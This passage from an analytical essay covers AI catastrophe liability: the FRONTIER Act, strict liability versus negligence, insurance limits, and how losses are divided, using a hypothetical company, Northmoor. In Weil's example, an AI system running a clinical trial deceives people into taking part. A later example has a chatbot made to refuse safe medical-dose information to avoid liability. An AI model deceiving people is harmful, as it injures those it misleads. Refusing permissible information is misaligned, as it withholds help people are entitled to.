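Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, before the FRONTIER Act, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum). The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). After the Hugging Face intrusion, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language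 to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

The bill would go further than SB 53. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company's framework would have to meet minimum federal requirements, making it harder for the company to promise very little. Loss of control would count as a reportable incident, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive the reports.

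The strictest duties would fall on developers with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation that could access the developer's unredacted records at any time. The verifier would assess whether the company's governance and safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. As in List's proposal, an outsider would continually examine how the company makes decisions. But the government would license the verifier, while the developer would only have to register. The developer would also choose and presumably pay its own verifier, so the bill would have the government's auditors report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

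A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, but no one would have to show that the company was at fault. A company that ignored the finding would still have difficulty claiming later that it didn't know about the risk.

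The bill's computing-power thresholds could leave gaps. The bill would not cover a developer that had never trained a model above the threshold, however dangerous its products were. Rep. Lori Trahan describes a power to raise the thresholds but mentions none to lower them. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, and it is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so states could presumably still bring cases like the California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI.

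## Compensation and who pays it

Punishing Northmoor after a blackout would not in itself pay anyone's hospital bill. Whether it owes its victims compensation is a separate question.

### Fault, risk and profit

Fault is the most familiar reason for making someone pay. Northmoor harmed people by failing to compare two version numbers, so it should compensate them. None of its staff is culpable, so this reason applies only if the company itself is. Petrin notes that, strict liability aside, the law has traditionally made companies pay by attributing a human being's wrong to them. A court that followed that tradition might award Northmoor's victims nothing.

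A company can also owe compensation because it created the risk. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for his neighbour's broken windows even if he took every precaution, because he exposed her to a danger she had not chosen.

Profit is another possible reason for owing compensation. In the English case *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. The court held that "if a person uses a dangerous machine, he should pay for the damage", and that if the machine did not earn enough to cover the damage, its owner should stop using it. But profit is not enough without risk, since a candle maker who profits from a blackout owes the victims nothing. Profit is also not necessary, since Northmoor would still owe compensation if it had lost money that year. Profit is more useful for deciding how to divide compensation than for deciding whether anyone owes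 it.

Neither risk nor profit requires a culpable company, so an individualist can appeal to both.

### Weil's proposal

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which are uncommon and can do serious harm even when everyone is careful. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would add developing the most advanced AI to this category. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that AI companies take too many risks because other people bear much of the possible harm. Making the companies pay for that harm would give them a reason to prevent it.

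He prefers liability to detailed safety rules because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, and the companies are better placed than a regulator to find out. He also prefers strict liability to negligence, because a negligence rule only requires companies to take established precautions, whereas a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to invent better ones.

Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil proposes charging companies for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants, so each would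 recover $20 million on top of compensation for their own harm.

The extra $2 billion would be punitive damages, which courts normally reserve for malicious or reckless defendants. Weil would no longer require malice or recklessness, so the damages would work more like a price than a punishment, and a company could owe them without being culpable. They would also be 200 times the ordinary damages, and he acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to approve such high multiples. He thinks state courts could make the change, but that legislation would give companies clearer warning.

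Two American bills take opposite approaches to developers' liability for AI catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models strictly liable for catastrophes, including any that killed at least a hundred people. It would exempt models built for one well-defined task in a constrained setting, and that exemption might cover Northmoor. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for disasters of similar size if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Under a law like that, whether ten thousand families received anything would depend on whether the developer had been reckless or only negligent.

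### Objections to strict liability

A developer often earns only a small part of the value its product creates. Northmoor's system prevents forty deaths a year and causes an average of ten. If courts valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, insurance against liability for those ten deaths would cost at least $100 million a year. If Northmoor earned only $60 million a year from the system, it would withdraw the system, and on average thirty more people would die each year.

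Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits directly, with grants or prizes, rather than by letting companies leave their victims uncompensated. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a general subsidy would not fix a company's incentives in particular cases. Suppose a chatbot can tell people the safe dose of a common medicine, and a few of them will use the answer to harm themselves. A developer that must pay for every such injury has a reason to make the chatbot refuse, however large its subsidy. Under a negligence rule, the developer has to pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

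This is a strong objection to strict liability for everything an AI system might do. It is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, though Northmoor's system shows that even a product that could cause a catastrophe can save more lives than it takes.

Strict liability might also deter careful companies, since they would have to pay even after doing everything right. Slabe points out that society loses little if liability deters some shipments of nuclear waste, while the possible uses of AI are much broader. A developer could add that it is unfair to make it pay for behaviour that nobody knows how to rule out. But that is why the law makes the owner of a tiger pay. If no amount of care can make an activity safe, someone will bear the cost of the accidents, and it seems fairer for that to be the party that decided to go ahead.

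Weil also thinks negligence law cannot hold a company liable if it took every known precaution and its only mistake was releasing the system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 House of Lords case that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan seems right on this point, because releasing a dangerous system can itself be careless.

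Proving causation is difficult under either rule. If criminals use an AI model to black out a city, the victims may have to show which model the criminals used and that they could not have caused the blackout without it. Strict liability does not remove that burden, but it does spare victims from having to prove that the company's carelessness, rather than some other feature of its conduct, caused the harm. If Northmoor had skipped a month of tests, for example, it might be impossible to tell whether those tests would have revealed the fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of negligence is strong. In one 1998 case, an appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

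Ramakrishnan also worries that companies will choose not to know how people use their models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps records of its use, while one that publishes the model for anyone to download does not, so the riskier choice leaves less evidence. Publishing a model without a good reason could count against the developer under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability.

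### Illustration: limited assets

Suppose a company's new AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and the company is strictly liable. The expected loss is $10 trillion ÷ 1,000, or $10 billion. But the company is worth $500 billion, so it can pay at most 5 per cent of the harm. Its expected payment is $500 billion ÷ 1,000, or $0.5 billion. Other people bear the remaining $9.5 billion of the expected loss.

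Suppose a safeguard costing $2 billion would remove the danger. It would save the public far more than it cost, but a company that considered only its own finances would not buy it, because the company itself would save only $0.5 billion. A safeguard that cut the harm in half, to $5 trillion, would be worth $5 billion to everyone together but nothing to the company, because the harm would bankrupt it either way.

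Even the 5 per cent is optimistic, because much of a company's value comes from the profits investors expect, and few investors would expect any after a disaster on this scale.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here. If the safeguard that halved the harm also gave the company a 50% chance of persuading a jury that it had been careful, the company's expected payment would fall from $500 million to $250 million, so it would have a reason to spend up to $250 million on the safeguard. The disadvantage is that victims would get nothing if the jury cleared the company.

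### Insurance and paying before the harm

If the company had to insure the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be at least $10 billion. It would then pay for the whole expected loss in advance, so the $2 billion safeguard would be worth buying. But nobody sells that much insurance. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil put the largest available policies at about $10 billion, a thousandth of the harm in the example.

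AI companies have much less cover than that. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, says that OpenAI could reportedly obtain only about $300 million in cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

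Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors in these bonds put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment, but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, assume that investors would demand 10 to 14 per cent a year to cover AI. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. That would help after a serious accident, but $500 million is only 0.005 per cent of $10 trillion.

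Insurance can still make a company more careful if the insurer inspects its work and charges more for dangerous systems. Weil would require more cover as a system's dangerous capabilities increased, and would bar a company from deploying the system if it could neither buy the cover nor set aside enough capital. Taken literally, this would ban the system in the example, since nobody could cover $10 trillion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests a requirement that focuses on catastrophes and encourages a specialised insurer or one that its policyholders own jointly. Trout would not let a developer rely solely on an insurer it owned, because the developer would still bear the risk.

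Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is not a substitute for liability. A company that will never have to pay its victims has little reason to buy insurance that compensates them.

Weil's punitive damages would also make companies pay before a catastrophe, but only if smaller accidents happen first. Suppose the system in the example has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the danger. A court would have to award $100 billion after that accident for the company's expected payment to reach $10 billion. At a one-in-a-hundred chance, the award would have to be $1 trillion, twice what the company is worth. Weil accepts that his approach works poorly if such warnings are unlikely.

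### Who bears a judgment

When a court orders a company to pay, the money comes from people. Shareholders lose first, but limited liability normally limits their loss to what they invested. If Northmoor owes $100 billion and has $2 billion, the victims cannot collect the rest from its shareholders' personal assets. The Future of Life Institute's bill would keep this protection for passive investors and for board members who do not manage the development of AI. A parent company that ran the work day to day would be liable. An early investor who sold her shares the week before the blackout keeps her profit, and the buyer bears the loss.

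Staff paid in shares lose money in the same way, and are often more exposed than outside investors such as pension funds, which may own shares in a thousand companies. An engineer at Northmoor can lose her savings and her job at the same time.

Customers pay if Northmoor raises its prices to cover premiums and damages. They can also pay through their contracts, as CSIS describes, when AI companies cap what they owe business customers, who then bear the remaining losses or pass them on to consumers. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void any agreement that required someone else to cover a developer's liability under the bill. Geistfeld (2026) writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability duplicates insurance that potential victims already have. If the duplication costs them more than the extra safety is worth, the rule leaves them worse off.

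Insurers bear a loss only if they agreed to cover it, and many are seeking to exclude AI-related damage from companies' policies. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of these requests. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes such exclusions spreading through general and professional liability insurance.

The victims and the state bear the remaining costs, through lost income, public hospitals and disability benefits. Governments sometimes agree to this in advance. America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes nuclear operators buy insurance but limits their liability, so the public bears the cost of any damage above the limit. CSIS recommends preparing a similar arrangement for AI. Weil objects that it would relieve developers of the risks they most need to worry about. He has the better argument about prevention,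 but a public fund could pay victims without relieving developers of those risks if the government recovered what it could from the company.

### Whether employees may complain

An engineer who worked carefully could object if people treated the fall in the value of her shares as a punishment, but she would find it harder to object to the fall itself. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith has to return it, even though nobody blames him. Similarly, part of the value of her shares existed only because Northmoor was exposing the public to a danger without paying for it, and her good faith does not entitle her to that part.

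She has a better complaint if executives persuaded her to take shares instead of salary while hiding the danger from her, or if the company cannot pay wages she has already earned.

Suppose three people at Northmoor have to bear $1 million of the cost between them. An executive has gained $8 million from the company's shares, an engineer $1.9 million and a canteen cook $100,000.

| | Executive | Engineer | Cook |
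|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $333,333 | $333,333 | $333,333 |
| In proportion to benefit | $800,000 | $190,000 | $10,000 |
| By fault, if nobody is at fault | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| By fault, if only the executive is | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Equal division is simple, but the cook would pay more than three times what she gained. Dividing the bill equally may not make anyone more careful either. In *The Case Against Collective Liability*, Dillbary (2021) considers rules that make a whole group pay, such as holding a surgical team jointly liable for a misplaced sponge. These rules are usually defended on the grounds that members will watch each other and identify the culprit, but Dillbary argues that they can instead give people who know what happened a reason to keep quiet or lie.

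Dividing the cost by fault is fairest when someone was at fault, and an executive who ignored a warning should pay before the cook does. But it raises no money in the original Northmoor case, where every employee has an excuse. Dividing the cost by benefit works whether or not anyone was at fault, and it never takes more from people than they gained, as long as the total gains cover the cost. A fall in the share price roughly divides the cost by benefit, because those with the most shares lose the most, but everyone who has already sold loses nothing.

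The same choice arises between companies. Suppose Northmoor had built its system on another developer's model. Most American states would let the victims collect the full damages from either company, which could then recover part of them from the other. If the companies split the damages by fault, a careful developer would owe nothing. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, each developer would pay according to how much it contributed to the harm, which makes more sense when liability does not depend on fault.

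### What money cannot do

Compensatory damages are meant to leave victims as well off as if the injury had never happened. Money can replace a freezer of spoiled food and can come close to making up for a month's lost wages, but it cannot compensate the man who died when his ventilator lost power. His daughter can receive his lost income and something for her grief. Weil notes that American damages for a death generally leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim, so they understate the loss even in monetary terms.

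Offering to compensate victims does not make it permissible to put them at risk. A company that set aside $100 billion to compensate for ten thousand deaths would have planned responsibly for its debts, but it would still have no right to cause those deaths. Some disasters would also make compensation impossible, because a collapse of the legal system would leave no court to award it and human extinction would leave nobody to receive it.
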